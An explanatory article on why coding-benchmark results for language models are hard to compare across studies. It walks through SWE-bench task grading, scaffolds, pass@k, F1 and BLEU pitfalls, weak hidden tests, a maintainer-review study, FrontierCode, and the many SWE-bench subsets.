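# Why results of language models on software engineering tasks are hard to compare across studies

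## How a coding score is produced and when two scores can be compared

Large language models (LLMs) are programs trained on very large amounts of text, much of it source code, to produce more text. Developers use them to write code, fix bugs, write tests and review code changes, and researchers study how well the models do these jobs. Researchers usually use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading answers. They run a model on the tasks, grade its answers by the rule and report a score, often a percentage. Readers then compare that score with one from another paper to decide which model or tool is better.

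Comparisons often go wrong because two percentages under the same benchmark name can come from quite different experiments. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) describe trying to decide which of two reports to cite. The reports gave scores about ten points apart for nominally the same model on the same benchmark. After an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code, they still weren't sure. The two teams had wrapped the model in different software, and one of the software packages had since changed version. Following a single task from start to finish shows how such differences can add up to ten points or to nothing.

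### One task, from bug report to verdict

The benchmark in that story belongs to the SWE-bench family. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, built the original out of GitHub, a website where programmers keep and discuss code. On GitHub, a user who finds a bug opens an "issue" describing it, and a developer who has a fix offers it as a "pull request". The team collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue and that also changed the project's tests, and then ran each candidate to check that it worked as a task. That left 2,294 tasks. (Several later test sets carry the SWE-bench name too, with other selections of tasks.)

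One of the tasks comes from Django, a framework for building websites, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reprints its fix. Django checks each new username against a pattern, and according to the issue, the pattern accepts a name with an invisible line break at the end. This happens because the pattern ends in `$`, which in Python matches at the very end of the text but also just before a final line break. The fix replaces `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end, in two places in one file. The average SWE-bench fix is much larger, editing about 33 lines in a codebase of some 438,000.

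The model receives the issue text and the whole repository as it stood before the developer's fix, but not the tests used to grade its answer.

On its own, though, a language model only turns text into more text, so it can't open a file or run a program. Researchers call the software that does this a scaffold. It gives the model tools, manages its context (the text the model has to work from) and decides when it stops. Many current scaffolds run a loop, which *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) breaks down into observing, inspecting, choosing and acting. On the Django task, the model might first request a search for "UsernameValidator". The scaffold runs the search and returns the result, the model requests the file, then an edit, and so on until the model signals that it is finished or the scaffold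 stops it. Jimenez and colleagues used a much simpler scaffold in their first experiments, which also produced a SWE-bench score. A keyword search picked out files, the software pasted in as many as would fit, and the model had to write its fix in a single reply.

(Many sources say "harness" for scaffold, which invites confusion, because the program that grades the answers is a harness as well. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* keeps them apart as the "agent harness" and the "evaluation harness".)

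The model's final output is a patch, a text file that lists which lines to remove from the code and which to add. The grading program restores the repository to its state before the fix, adds the hidden tests and applies the patch. If the patch doesn't apply, the program tries to repair the patch's formatting and applies it once more. Then it runs the tests. According to SWE-bench's *Frequently Asked Questions*, grading now has to run inside Docker, a system that packages a program with a fixed set of supporting software, so that the results are the same on different computers.

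The hidden tests are of two kinds. Jimenez and colleagues sorted them by running each task's tests before and after the human developer's fix. Tests that failed before and passed afterwards, labeled FAIL_TO_PASS in the benchmark's files, show whether the bug is gone. Tests that passed both times, labeled PASS_TO_PASS, show whether the rest of the software still works. For the username bug, a FAIL_TO_PASS test would check that Django rejects a name ending in a line break, and a PASS_TO_PASS test would check that it still accepts ordinary names. Both kinds are necessary, because a patch that made Django reject every username would pass the first test. The median task has one FAIL_TO_PASS test and 51 PASS_TO_PASS tests.

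A patch resolves the task only if every test of both kinds passes, with no partial credit, and a test missing from the output counts as a failure. The tests check what the software does, so the patch can differ from the developer's. For example, a patch that left the pattern alone and added a separate check for line breaks should also pass.

The last step is to calculate the resolve rate, the share of a benchmark's tasks whose hidden tests all pass after the model's change. Jimenez and colleagues define it as the percentage of tasks resolved, whereas the SWE-bench question page defines it as the percentage of *submitted* tasks resolved. A system that crashes on 100 of 500 tasks, submits patches for the other 400 and resolves 240 of them would score 48% by the first definition and 60% by the second.

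### What goes into the number

The percentage reported in a paper depends on many choices. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of the companies that make the models, sorts these into how evaluators set up the benchmark and how they access the model. Moghadasi and Ghaderi list what a reader would need to know about a run, including its date. For coding tasks, these choices and details fall into roughly eight parts.

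| Part | What it covers | How two studies might differ |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Which issues and repositories, from which version of the benchmark | One runs every task, the other a sample |
| Tests | The hidden tests, and the version of the program that applies them | One uses a release that corrects a faulty test |
| Measure | The rule that turns test results into one number | One divides by all tasks, the other by tasks submitted |
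| Model snapshot | One dated, fixed version of a model | One uses gpt-4-0613, the other whatever "GPT-4" meant that week |
| Settings | Prompt, randomness, effort, length limits | One allows the model far more text per task |
| Scaffold | Tools, management of context, stopping rule | One runs a loop, the other asks for a single reply |
| Machine | The computers and containers where the agent works and the tests run, and the service that hosts the model | One stops slow test runs sooner |
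| Attempts | Tries per task, and how the study combines them | One averages three tries, the other keeps the best |

A snapshot differs from a product name because a provider can point the same name at a new version of the model without notice, which is why Moghadasi and Ghaderi ask for the run date. The settings include temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each next piece of text; reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through before it answers; and the context limit, which caps how much text it can take in at once. The snapshot, the prompt and these settings together make up the configuration of a run. Baltes and colleagues give an example of how to record one: a GPT-4 model in version 0125-Preview, temperature 0.7, at most 512 tokens (word fragments) of output, a particular random seed, run on 10 January 2025.

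The table shows why a difference between two scores can be credited to a single part only if the other parts are equal, or if there is good reason to think they matter little. The first condition is the same as in an experiment, where you change one thing and leave the rest alone.

The second condition is harder to meet than it sounds. Somebody must have varied the part in question while holding the others fixed, and their findings may not carry over to other studies. For example, a limit of twenty minutes per task makes no difference to a model that always finishes in five, but it could greatly lower the score of one that usually needs forty. A study of the first model would correctly report that the time limit hardly matters, but that finding would not justify ignoring the limit in a study of the second.

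Whether two scores can be compared also depends on what you want to know. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, point out that each entry on a leaderboard (a public ranking of scores) comes from a model paired with a scaffold. Somebody choosing a coding tool can compare scores from different scaffolds, because the scaffold is part of the product. Somebody who asks which model is better needs the same scaffold on both sides, and for that purpose the SWE-bench team runs every model inside one deliberately minimal scaffold, mini-SWE-agent. Both comparisons still require the same tasks, tests and number of attempts.

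### Two invented papers

In a hypothetical example, Paper A reports that its system resolves 62% of 300 tasks, with three attempts per task. Paper B reports 66% of 500 tasks, with one attempt per task and a newer snapshot of the same model. Neither paper gives much detail about its scaffold or machines. These results alone don't show whether B's system is better.

"Three attempts" could mean that paper A ran every task three times and averaged the results. In that case, 62% is an estimate of the success rate of a single attempt, and a steadier one than a single run would give. It could also mean that a task counts as solved if any of the three attempts passed, a measure called pass@3. A's single-attempt rate could then be anywhere from about 28% to 62%. It would be 62% if the system always solved certain tasks and never solved the others, because extra tries would add nothing. It would be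 about 28% if the system had the same chance of success on every task and every try, because 1 − 0.72³ is about 0.62, where 0.72 is the chance that one try fails.

The two systems were also tested on different sets of tasks. Even if all of A's 300 tasks are among B's 500, up to 200 of the 330 tasks B resolved could lie outside A's set. We can therefore tell from B's total score only that it resolved between 130 and 300 of A's tasks, or 43% to 100%. The sets may also overlap much less. SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified, which are about these sizes, have only 93 tasks in common by Liu and colleagues' count.

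Chance also affects which tasks end up in a set. Even if both sets were random draws from one large pool of bugs and the two papers matched in every other respect, including one attempt per task, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about 3 points in A's favour to about 11 points in B's.

A reader of the two papers can conclude that:

- each system, run the way its own authors ran it, resolved a bit under two thirds of its own tasks by its own counting rule;
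- a gap of four points is small enough for the choice of tasks alone to produce it.

A reader can't conclude that:

- the newer snapshot is better than the older one, let alone four points better;
- system B would beat system A on A's tasks, or on anybody else's;
- A's scaffold is worse than B's, or that a second and third attempt helped A.

The published numbers fit A being the stronger system, if its 300 tasks were harder, but they also fit B being far ahead, if A solves only 35% on the first try. It would help if paper A reported its first-attempt rate and if both papers listed the tasks they resolved, so that readers could compare the systems on any tasks they share. Paper B could also run the older snapshot in its own scaffold on its own 500 tasks, which would show directly what the new snapshot adds there.

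### Baselines, artefacts and repeated studies

That extra run of the older snapshot would be a baseline, the existing method or model against which a new one is measured. A baseline needn't be a language model; Baltes and colleagues include traditional algorithms that do the same job with less computing. A baseline is useful because it shares everything with the new method except the thing being tested. If paper B had simply copied A's 62% into its results table as the baseline, the comparison would have included every difference between the two papers.

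Researchers need comparable scores because few of them start from scratch. A third team might read that a way of searching a repository adds five points, and want to combine it with an idea of their own to see whether the gains add up. They can do that if the five points came from the search method. If the points came from a newer snapshot or an easier set of tasks, the team will spend months improving something that never worked and repeat the error in their own paper. Baltes and colleagues link the choice of benchmarks and measures to cumulative progress for much the same reason. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) raise the related concern that a study whose results can't be reproduced only shows what the technology could do at one moment, so later work can't build on it.

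Most of the vocabulary for checking whether somebody can get the same results again comes from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that publishes much of computer science's research. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* defines an artefact as a digital object that the authors made for a study or that the experiment produced, such as software, scripts, input data or raw results. For an LLM study, the main artefacts are the code, data and prompts published with the paper.

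In both a reproduction and a replication, a different team gets the same result, but a reproduction uses the original artefact and a replication uses material the team built independently. To reproduce paper A, you'd run its scripts on its 300 tasks with three attempts each and see whether the score is close to 62%. To replicate it, you'd write your own scaffold from the paper's description and see whether it does as well. A failed reproduction casts doubt on the reported score, while a failed replication is harder to interpret because any part the paper didn't describe might have caused the difference.

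ACM swapped its definitions of the two words in 2020 to match how other sciences use them (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020), so older papers may have the meanings reversed.

Studies of commercial models don't fit either definition neatly. A second team may have all of the original scripts, but if the provider has since changed the model, the "same experimental setup" in ACM's definition of a reproduction no longer exists. The published material is often incomplete as well, so the team has to fill the gaps itself. Angermeir and colleagues therefore use "reproduction" and "replication" interchangeably for their own attempts to repeat such studies, and Baltes and colleagues follow them. When either group writes that somebody "replicated" a result, readers have to check whose code that person ran.

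## Studies that use different tasks and different measures

The two invented papers drew their tasks from the same family of benchmarks, but published studies often have less in common. For example, one team tests its method on short Python exercises and another on old bugs in Java libraries. Even teams that use the same tasks may count success in different ways.

### Hundreds of benchmarks, most of them for a few activities

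Hu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and Advancing Benchmarks for Evaluating Large Language Models in Software Engineering*, searched the literature and found 291 benchmarks published before June 2025 that researchers had used to test LLMs on software work. About three quarters of them date from 2022 or later, and 81 appeared in 2024.

Most of the 291 benchmarks fall under two activities. Hu and colleagues class 124 as help with coding, 102 of which involve generating code, and 111 as quality management. They class 25 as requirements and design, 25 as testing, 13 as maintenance and 6 as operating software that is already running. (The counts add up to more than 291 because 13 benchmarks cover several activities.) Python is by far the most common programming language, while Ruby, Kotlin and Solidity have only a handful of benchmarks each. So the evidence that one model is better than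 another "at software engineering" often comes from generating Python code.

Work on requirements, the documents that set out what software has to do, is one of the neglected activities, partly because companies keep these documents confidential. Researchers therefore keep returning to old public collections such as PROMISE, a set of 625 requirements from 2007. Hu and colleagues also doubt that one benchmark could serve everyone, because companies write requirements with different templates and vocabularies.

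Code review datasets have changed in what they test. *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 104 papers from 2015 to 2025 and sorts the work into 18 tasks. Of the 60 datasets from before LLMs, 16 tested whether a tool understood a change, for instance by splitting a large change into its parts or working out what else in the program it affects. Only one of the 31 newer datasets tests this as a separate task, while 22 cover peer review itself, such as writing review comments. Khan and colleagues note that some newer benchmarks test this understanding inside larger tasks, but a single score for the larger task doesn't show how well a model did on that part.

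### How rarely two studies share a dataset

A large supply of benchmarks would matter less if most researchers used the same few. Salsabil, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Next Model?*, give a way to check. They took 35 papers from the 2026 International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE), the field's flagship conference, each of which proposes a technique built on an LLM, and tested a newer model on the same data. Their results table names the datasets. Only five names clearly refer to the same dataset in more than one paper:

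| Dataset | Papers | What the papers used it for |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (164 short Python problems) | 4 | Two generate code, two debug or repair it; three report pass@1 and one reports accuracy |
| MBPP (short Python problems) | 2 | One generates code and reports pass@1, one repairs it and reports accuracy |
| LiveCodeBench (programming-contest problems) | 2 | Both generate code and report pass@1 |
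| xCodeEval (contest problems in many languages) | 2 | One repairs code and reports pass@5, one generates code and reports pass@1 |
| Defects4J (real bugs in Java projects) | 2 | One repairs the bugs, one writes tests and reports how much code they exercise |

All the entries in that table come from eight papers. Two other papers list a dataset abbreviated FSD, but one is about generating behaviour models from requirements and the other is about finding bugs introduced by a code change, so the abbreviation may well stand for two different datasets. The remaining 25 papers share no dataset name with any other paper.

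Some of this is expected, because there is no reason to test a tool that reads server logs and a tool that translates database queries on the same tasks. But papers on the same activity also have little overlap. Salsabil and colleagues label nine of the papers as code generation, and of the 36 possible pairs among them, only one has a dataset in common.

Even those two methods are hard to compare. They score nearly the same on HumanEval (90.9% and 90.2%) but differ on LiveCodeBench (36.7% and 50.2%). The first method's scores come from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, and the second's from GPT-4o, so the 13.5-point gap on LiveCodeBench could come from the methods, the models, or both.

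The true overlap is probably somewhat higher than these counts. Salsabil and colleagues list only the data they used in their own runs. Those runs cover each paper's main experiment, and the papers may contain further comparisons.

### What it takes to link two methods

You can compare two methods directly if their studies used the same tasks and the same measure. Otherwise, you can compare them indirectly if both studies also tested the same third method. Suppose method A scores 50% on a dataset where a plain prompt scores 40%, and method B scores 85% on another dataset where the same plain prompt scores 80%. A gains ten points over the prompt and B gains five, so A looks better.

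The plain prompt tested in both papers is a weaker basis for comparing A and B than it seems. On the first dataset, the prompt failed on 60% of tasks and A failed on 50%. On the second, the prompt failed on 20% and B failed on 15%. A reduced the failure rate by more percentage points (10 versus 5), but B removed a larger share of the failures (a quarter versus a sixth). Both calculations assume that A's advantage would carry over to B's tasks, and nobody has run A on those tasks. The comparison also requires that both papers ran the plain prompt with the same model snapshot and settings.

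When papers share neither a dataset nor a competing method, their results cannot be compared. Each paper supports only the claim that its method beat the chosen alternatives on the chosen tasks. Ten such papers give ten separate short rankings that cannot be merged into one.

Researchers often build their own datasets because no existing one fits. One of the 35 ICSE papers proposes a tool that fills in missing arguments in calls to software libraries. To test it, the researchers deleted arguments from ordinary Python programs and used the deleted text as the correct answers. A new dataset is also a publishable contribution, as the 291 in Hu and colleagues' review suggest, while reusing an old one earns little credit.

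Old datasets also become less useful as models improve. When Salsabil and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a single prompt per problem, with no tools or retries, it scored between 98% and 100% on HumanEval in all four comparisons. At that level, the benchmark can't separate a good method from a better one. Part of such a score may also come from contamination, which means the model saw the problems or their solutions in training. Hu and colleagues cite contamination as a reason to keep making new benchmarks, along with the need to test abilities that the old ones don't cover.

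So each team's choice can be sensible and still leave readers with results that are hard to compare. A team that builds both the method and the test can also more easily end up with tasks that suit the method, even without meaning to.

### One attempt or several

Even papers that share a dataset can report different measures. Of the two xCodeEval papers, one reports pass@1 and the other pass@5, where pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task passes its tests. Among the 35 ICSE papers, seven report pass@1 in their main comparison, one reports pass@5 and one reports pass@10.

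Researchers usually estimate pass@k by generating n attempts per task, where n is at least k, and counting the number c that pass. For each task they compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

and then average over the tasks. Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no correct one, so subtracting it from 1 gives the share that contain at least one.

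If four of ten attempts at a task pass, there are C(10, 5) = 252 possible groups of five attempts, and C(6, 5) = 6 of them contain only failures. The estimate of pass@5 for that task is therefore 1 − 6/252, or about 98%. This is higher than the true value if the system has a 40% chance of passing each attempt and the attempts are independent, since pass@5 is then 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. The number of passes in ten attempts varies, but over many repetitions the estimates average out to the true value. The simpler method of putting the observed share of passes, c/n, into 1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ gives estimates that are too low on average.

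So a system that succeeds on 40% of single attempts can appear in a paper as "40%" if the paper reports pass@1, or as "92%" if it reports pass@5. Readers can't convert one figure into the other, because a pass@1 of 40% is consistent with any pass@5 between 40% and 92%.

Pass@5 makes sense when something can pick out the correct attempt, such as a test suite the developer already has. If the developer would have to read five answers to find the correct one, pass@1 is a better guide to how useful the model would be.

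Scores also depend on whether a measure gives partial credit. Hu and colleagues list two measures for APPS, a set of 10,000 programming problems. Test case average is the average share of tests that a model's programs pass, and strict accuracy is the share of problems for which the model's program passes every test. A model whose programs each pass nine tests out of ten would score 90% on test case average and 0% on strict accuracy.

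### Detectors and the share of faulty code

Many studies ask a model to classify code instead of writing it, for example to say whether a function contains a security flaw. These studies tend to report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of flagged items that are faulty, and recall is the share of faulty items that the model flags. F1 is low if either of them is low.

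F1 has an awkward property, which is that it depends on how much of the test set is faulty. Take a detector that flags 80% of faulty functions and also raises a false alarm on 20% of clean ones, and run it on two sets of 1,000 functions:

| | Half the functions faulty | 5% of the functions faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty functions | 500 | 50 |
| Faulty functions flagged | 400 | 40 |
| Clean functions flagged | 100 | 190 |
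| Recall | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.29 |

The detector behaves identically in both columns, but its F1 falls from 0.80 to 0.29 because the second set has far more clean code that it can wrongly flag. A team that tests on balanced data will therefore report a much higher F1 than a team that tests on data resembling a real codebase, where most functions are clean. Even a useless detector that flags every function scores 0.67 on the balanced set.

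This is why Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, avoided F1 when they measured how well AI reviewers tell good patches from bad ones. They averaged the share of wrong patches rejected and the share of correct patches accepted, which gives 0.80 for the detector in both columns. That makes studies easier to compare, but it hides the fact that when 5% of the code is faulty, the detector raises nearly five false alarms for every real fault it finds, which a buyer would want to know. The simplest remedy is to report recall and the false-alarm rate separately, so that readers can work out F1 for their own mix of code.

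Other choices of measure also change the score. Several requirements datasets in Hu and colleagues' review use F2, a version of F1 that gives recall more weight, and on the 5% set the same detector has an F2 of 0.47. Ranking by recall alone can reverse the order given by F1. In one comparison by Salsabil and colleagues, a published tool found 103 of 111 security flaws with no false alarms, while a single prompt to a newer model found all 111 but also raised 176 false alarms. The prompt has better recall, but its F1 is 0.56, against 0.96 for the tool.

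### Scores for resemblance

Some studies don't run the code but measure how closely the model's output resembles a reference answer written by a person. BLEU, which came from machine translation research, calculates the share of the output's words, and of its runs of two, three and four words, that also occur in the reference. It combines the four shares into one score, which it lowers if the output is shorter than the reference. ROUGE, which came from research on summaries, puts more weight on how much of the reference the output covers. CodeBLEU extends BLEU by also comparing the code's syntax and how values pass between variables. Exact match counts an output as correct only if it is identical to the reference.

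Similarity to a reference solution is a poor guide to whether code works. If the reference is `return a + b`, the output `return a - b` differs by one symbol and is wrong, while `return sum((a, b))` is correct for numbers but shares little with the reference beyond `return`, `a` and `b`. A common form of BLEU, with each name and symbol counted as a word, scores the wrong output 0.50 and the correct one 0.16. Khan and colleagues, summarising an earlier review of code-generation benchmarks, note that BLEU, ROUGE and CodeBLEU correlate only weakly with correctness.

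Papers that report BLEU don't all compute it the same way. The original version multiplies the four shares together, so a single zero makes the whole score zero. `return a - b` would score 0 under this version because it has no run of three or four words in common with the reference. The 0.50 comes from a variant that adds one to the counts for the longer runs so that short outputs don't all score 0. Versions also differ in how they split code into words, and in whether they average the scores of individual outputs or pool the counts over the whole dataset first.

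Resemblance scores are still used partly because some outputs, such as code-review comments, can't be run and tested. Khan and colleagues cite a review of 112 older code-review studies that found 457 different metrics, and most of those studies also built their own dataset. A newer benchmark, SWR-Bench, uses an LLM to check whether a generated review mentions the problems known to exist in each of 1,000 pull requests. Unlike a resemblance score, this measures whether the review is right, but the result depends on the LLM doing the checking.

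### Patches that pass and are still wrong

Running tests is a much better check on a patch than measuring its resemblance to a reference solution, but tests cover only the cases their writers thought of. Some wrong patches therefore pass the tests and are counted as successes in the resolve rate.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined the passing patches of three coding tools on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks that people had screened for fairness. The grading program runs only the test files that the original developer changed in the fix. When Wang and colleagues ran all the test files in each project, 7.8% of the passing patches failed. They then had an LLM write new tests designed to pass on the tool's patch and fail on the developer's, or the reverse, and found that 29.6% of the patches behaved differently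 from the developer's fix.

Different behaviour isn't necessarily wrong, since a bug report may allow several fixes. Wang and colleagues therefore inspected 77 of the differing patches by hand and found 28.6% of them certainly incorrect. In one case, the mathematics library SymPy wrongly reported imaginary coordinates when creating a point with a certain option off. The developer corrected the check, whereas the tool's patch skipped it whenever the option was off. This removed the false error but also allowed points that did have imaginary coordinates, which no existing test tried. Counting both kinds of failure, Wang and colleagues estimate that about 11% of passing patches are wrong and that this adds about six percentage points to the tools' resolve rates.

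Weak tests can change how tools rank because they don't inflate every score by the same amount. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents stronger tests for about half of a benchmark's 500 tasks, aimed at code that the old tests never reached and at deliberately faulty patches that they let through. Among patches from the 30 highest-scoring agents, the new tests rejected about a fifth of those previously counted as correct. The top agent's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it fell to fifth place.

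The stronger tests also reject some correct patches, so the true share of wrong patches is probably below a fifth. Shen and colleagues rechecked 60 Django patches that these tests reject and decided that eight were correct. Most of the eight had failed because the test required a detail that isn't in the issue, such as the name of a helper function. For 32 of the 55 patches they finally counted as wrong, an LLM judged that the issue might not require what the failing test checks.

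Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), who work at the AI coding company Tessl, take this objection further in *Position*. They argue that tests taken from a single reference fix will always penalise some valid alternatives and can't measure whether the code fits the project's design. They point out that people accept between 35% and 64% of the pull requests that AI agents open in live projects, while headline scores on SWE-bench Verified exceed 70%. The gap is suggestive, but the pull requests and the benchmark tasks are different work, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from the measure.

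### What maintainers would accept

A cleaner test gives the same patches to both kinds of judge. In 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran such a test with four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project. Two were from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest, all projects in SWE-bench Verified. Together they reviewed 296 patches that five models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

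The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them, and either accepted each patch or requested changes. The main analysis covers patches that passed the hidden tests and assumes the maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed. METR checked that assumption on 31 failed patches covering 27 issues and found only one issue where a valid fix had failed the tests.

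Maintainers disagree with each other and with their own earlier decisions, so METR measured how often they would reject good work. It mixed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before in with the models' patches, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose patches maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%.

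After that adjustment, the models scored on average 24 points lower when maintainers judged their patches than when tests did. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Some rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the bug.

The 24-point gap is less certain than METR's error margins suggest. METR says they leave out the uncertainty in the 68%, which rests on only 47 patches and has a 95% interval of about 54% to 80%. METR's two gaps imply that, before adjustment, the models averaged about 58% under the tests and 23% under the maintainers. Dividing the 23% by each end of the interval puts the adjusted gap between about 16 and 29 points, which is large throughout.

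There are other reasons to interpret the result with care. The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn and 43 for pytest. The maintainers had no automated checks to help them, and some may have recognised the old human patches. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would read the reviewer's comments and try again. METR says that better prompting might fix many of the rejected patches, and it doesn't present the result as a limit on what the models can do.

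The more important finding for comparing models is that the gap between resolve rates and merge decisions depends on the model. GPT-5's passing patches had substantially more quality problems than those of the Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4 barely beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet on accepted patches, though many of its failures had shifted from code that failed the tests to code that worked but was untidy. Readers could therefore reach different conclusions about which upgrade was worthwhile, depending on which measure they used.

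### FrontierCode: mergeability as a benchmark

Hiring maintainers for every new model would be slow and expensive, so Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, tried to write their judgement down once and reuse it. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that more than 20 open-source maintainers built from projects they look after, spending over 40 hours on each task.

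Each task has a list of criteria. Some are ordinary hidden tests. Others check that the patch changes only certain files or stays within a certain size, or that the agent's own tests fail on the original broken code, since a test that passes there can't detect the bug. When a correct solution uses different names from the reference, an LLM adapts the tests to fit it. An LLM also grades style and design against written instructions.

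In FrontierCode, the maintainer marks each criterion as a blocker, which a solution must meet to be merged, or a non-blocker. The pass rate is the share of solutions that meet every blocker. The score is an average over all solutions, in which those that meet every blocker earn the weighted share of all criteria they meet and the rest earn zero. If 4 of 10 solutions meet every blocker and those 4 earn 80% of the available weight on average, the pass rate is 40% and the score is 32%, and either is a legitimate result to report for FrontierCode.

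The set of tasks matters at least as much. Lu and colleagues report results on all 150 tasks, the 100 hardest and the 50 hardest. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8%, 34.3% and 13.4% respectively, and Kimi K2.6, the best open model at the time, scored 37%, 16% and 3.8%. Opus 4.8 therefore scored 1.4 times as high as Kimi on the full set and 3.5 times as high on the 50 hardest tasks. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page, which covers a later revision, shows the score on the 100 hardest tasks but not the pass rate.

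FrontierCode partly addresses the complaint about tests. Cognition's own analysis puts its rate of wrongly accepted solutions 81% below that of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. But its grades also depend on particular people's preferences. In one task, a model had to route every warning in a program through a new function. Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a multi-line warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output was identical, but the maintainer had made this a blocker, because parts of the same warning would end up in different places if somebody later changed where warnings go. Many reviewers would agree with that decision, but some would accept the code. In METR's study, maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches their own projects had once accepted.

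Outsiders also can't easily check the grades, since Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination. The models don't all run in the same scaffold. Epoch AI lists Claude Code, Codex, mini-SWE-agent and Cognition's Devin among the scaffolds used.

Model rankings shifted when Cognition changed the tasks and grading in its next version of the benchmark, *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). Compared with version 1.1, the tasks came from 55% more repositories and carried 43% more blocking criteria, and the reference solutions changed 89% more lines on average. Cognition published scores for the same eight models on both versions, each at its best reasoning effort. Claude Opus 5.5 stayed first, with its score falling from 54.6% to 45.5%. SWE-2 dropped from third place to sixth, and its score fell from 50.0% to 23.9%. The gap between the best and worst models grew from under 11 points to nearly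 28.

Cognition reasonably presents the wider spread as an advantage, because the benchmark now separates strong models from weak ones more clearly. But the tasks and the grading criteria changed together, so the published scores are not enough to tell which change lowered SWE-2's score. SWE-2 may struggle with long tasks, if the larger tasks lowered its score, or with unstated requirements, if the stricter criteria did. Separating the two effects would require running the new tasks under the old criteria or the old tasks under the new criteria.

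## One benchmark name, several different test sets

Cognition at least gave its revised benchmark a new number. Often the name stays the same, or nearly the same, while the tasks behind it change. SWE-bench is the clearest case, because so many papers and product announcements quote it. These are the versions a reader is most likely to meet:

| Test set | Tasks | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
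| SWE-bench | 2,294 | The original collection of 2023 |
| SWE-bench Lite | 300 | An easier selection from the original |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | Tasks from the original that passed human screening |
| Verified as Anthropic ran it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 | Verified without 11 tasks |
| Verified as Epoch AI runs it | 484 | Verified without 16 tasks |
| Verified as OpenAI ran it for o3 and GPT-5 | 477 | Verified without 23 tasks |
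| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | A random sample of Verified |
| SWE-Bench Pro, public part | 731 | Newer and longer tasks from 11 other projects |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 642 | Pro after repairs and removals |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2, Hard split | 51 | V2 tasks that several models failed |

### From 2,294 tasks to 477

Some of the original 2,294 tasks are close to impossible for anybody who hasn't seen the developer's fix. In one, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn reports that a function ignores its `copy` option. To pass the hidden test, the model's code must warn that the option is deprecated, using wording the developers chose in a later discussion that the model never sees.

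OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers reviewed a random 1,699 of SWE-bench's 2,294 tasks. Three developers rated each task separately, and OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three saw a serious problem. This removed 68.3% of the reviewed tasks. From the remaining 540 or so, OpenAI kept as many of the time-consuming tasks as it could and drew the rest at random to reach 500.

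GPT-4o scored 16% on SWE-bench and 33.2% on Verified with the same scaffold. Part of that rise could have come from a larger share of easy tasks, so OpenAI compared scores within groups of tasks that would take a developer about the same time to fix. Scores rose within these groups too, which suggests that the screening removed unfair tasks and not just hard ones. SWE-bench Lite also produces higher scores, but mainly because it uses easier tasks. If GPT-4o solved a third of the tasks kept after screening, it must have solved roughly 8% of the discarded ones to reach 16% overall, so not all of those were impossible.

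Evaluators then often ran only part of Verified. OpenAI tested its o3 model on a fixed set of 477 tasks that worked on its own computers, and reported a best result of 71%. A model that solves 340 of those tasks scores 71.3% if you divide by 477 and 68.0% if you divide by 500. The lower figure counts the 23 missing tasks as failures, even though nobody ran them. If the model had solved all 23, its score on the full set would be 72.6%.

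OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* is clear about which tasks it left out. It reports a score of 54.6%, says this would fall to 52.1% if the 23 omitted tasks counted as failures, and lists those tasks by name. Seven of the 23 come from the plotting library matplotlib, so the omitted tasks aren't a random sample.

In practice, the missing tasks may change scores very little. According to its SWE-bench Verified page, Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks that don't run reliably on its machines, for example because their tests need network access. At worst, this could change a score by 3.2 points. But other people's runs have solved 11 of the 16 at least once, and removing all 16 would lower GPT-5 mini's score on the public leaderboard only from 59.9% to 59.8%. Leaving out 23 tasks can change a score by at most 4.6 points, so it could explain a three-point gap between a score on 477 tasks and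 one on 500, but not a fifteen-point gap.

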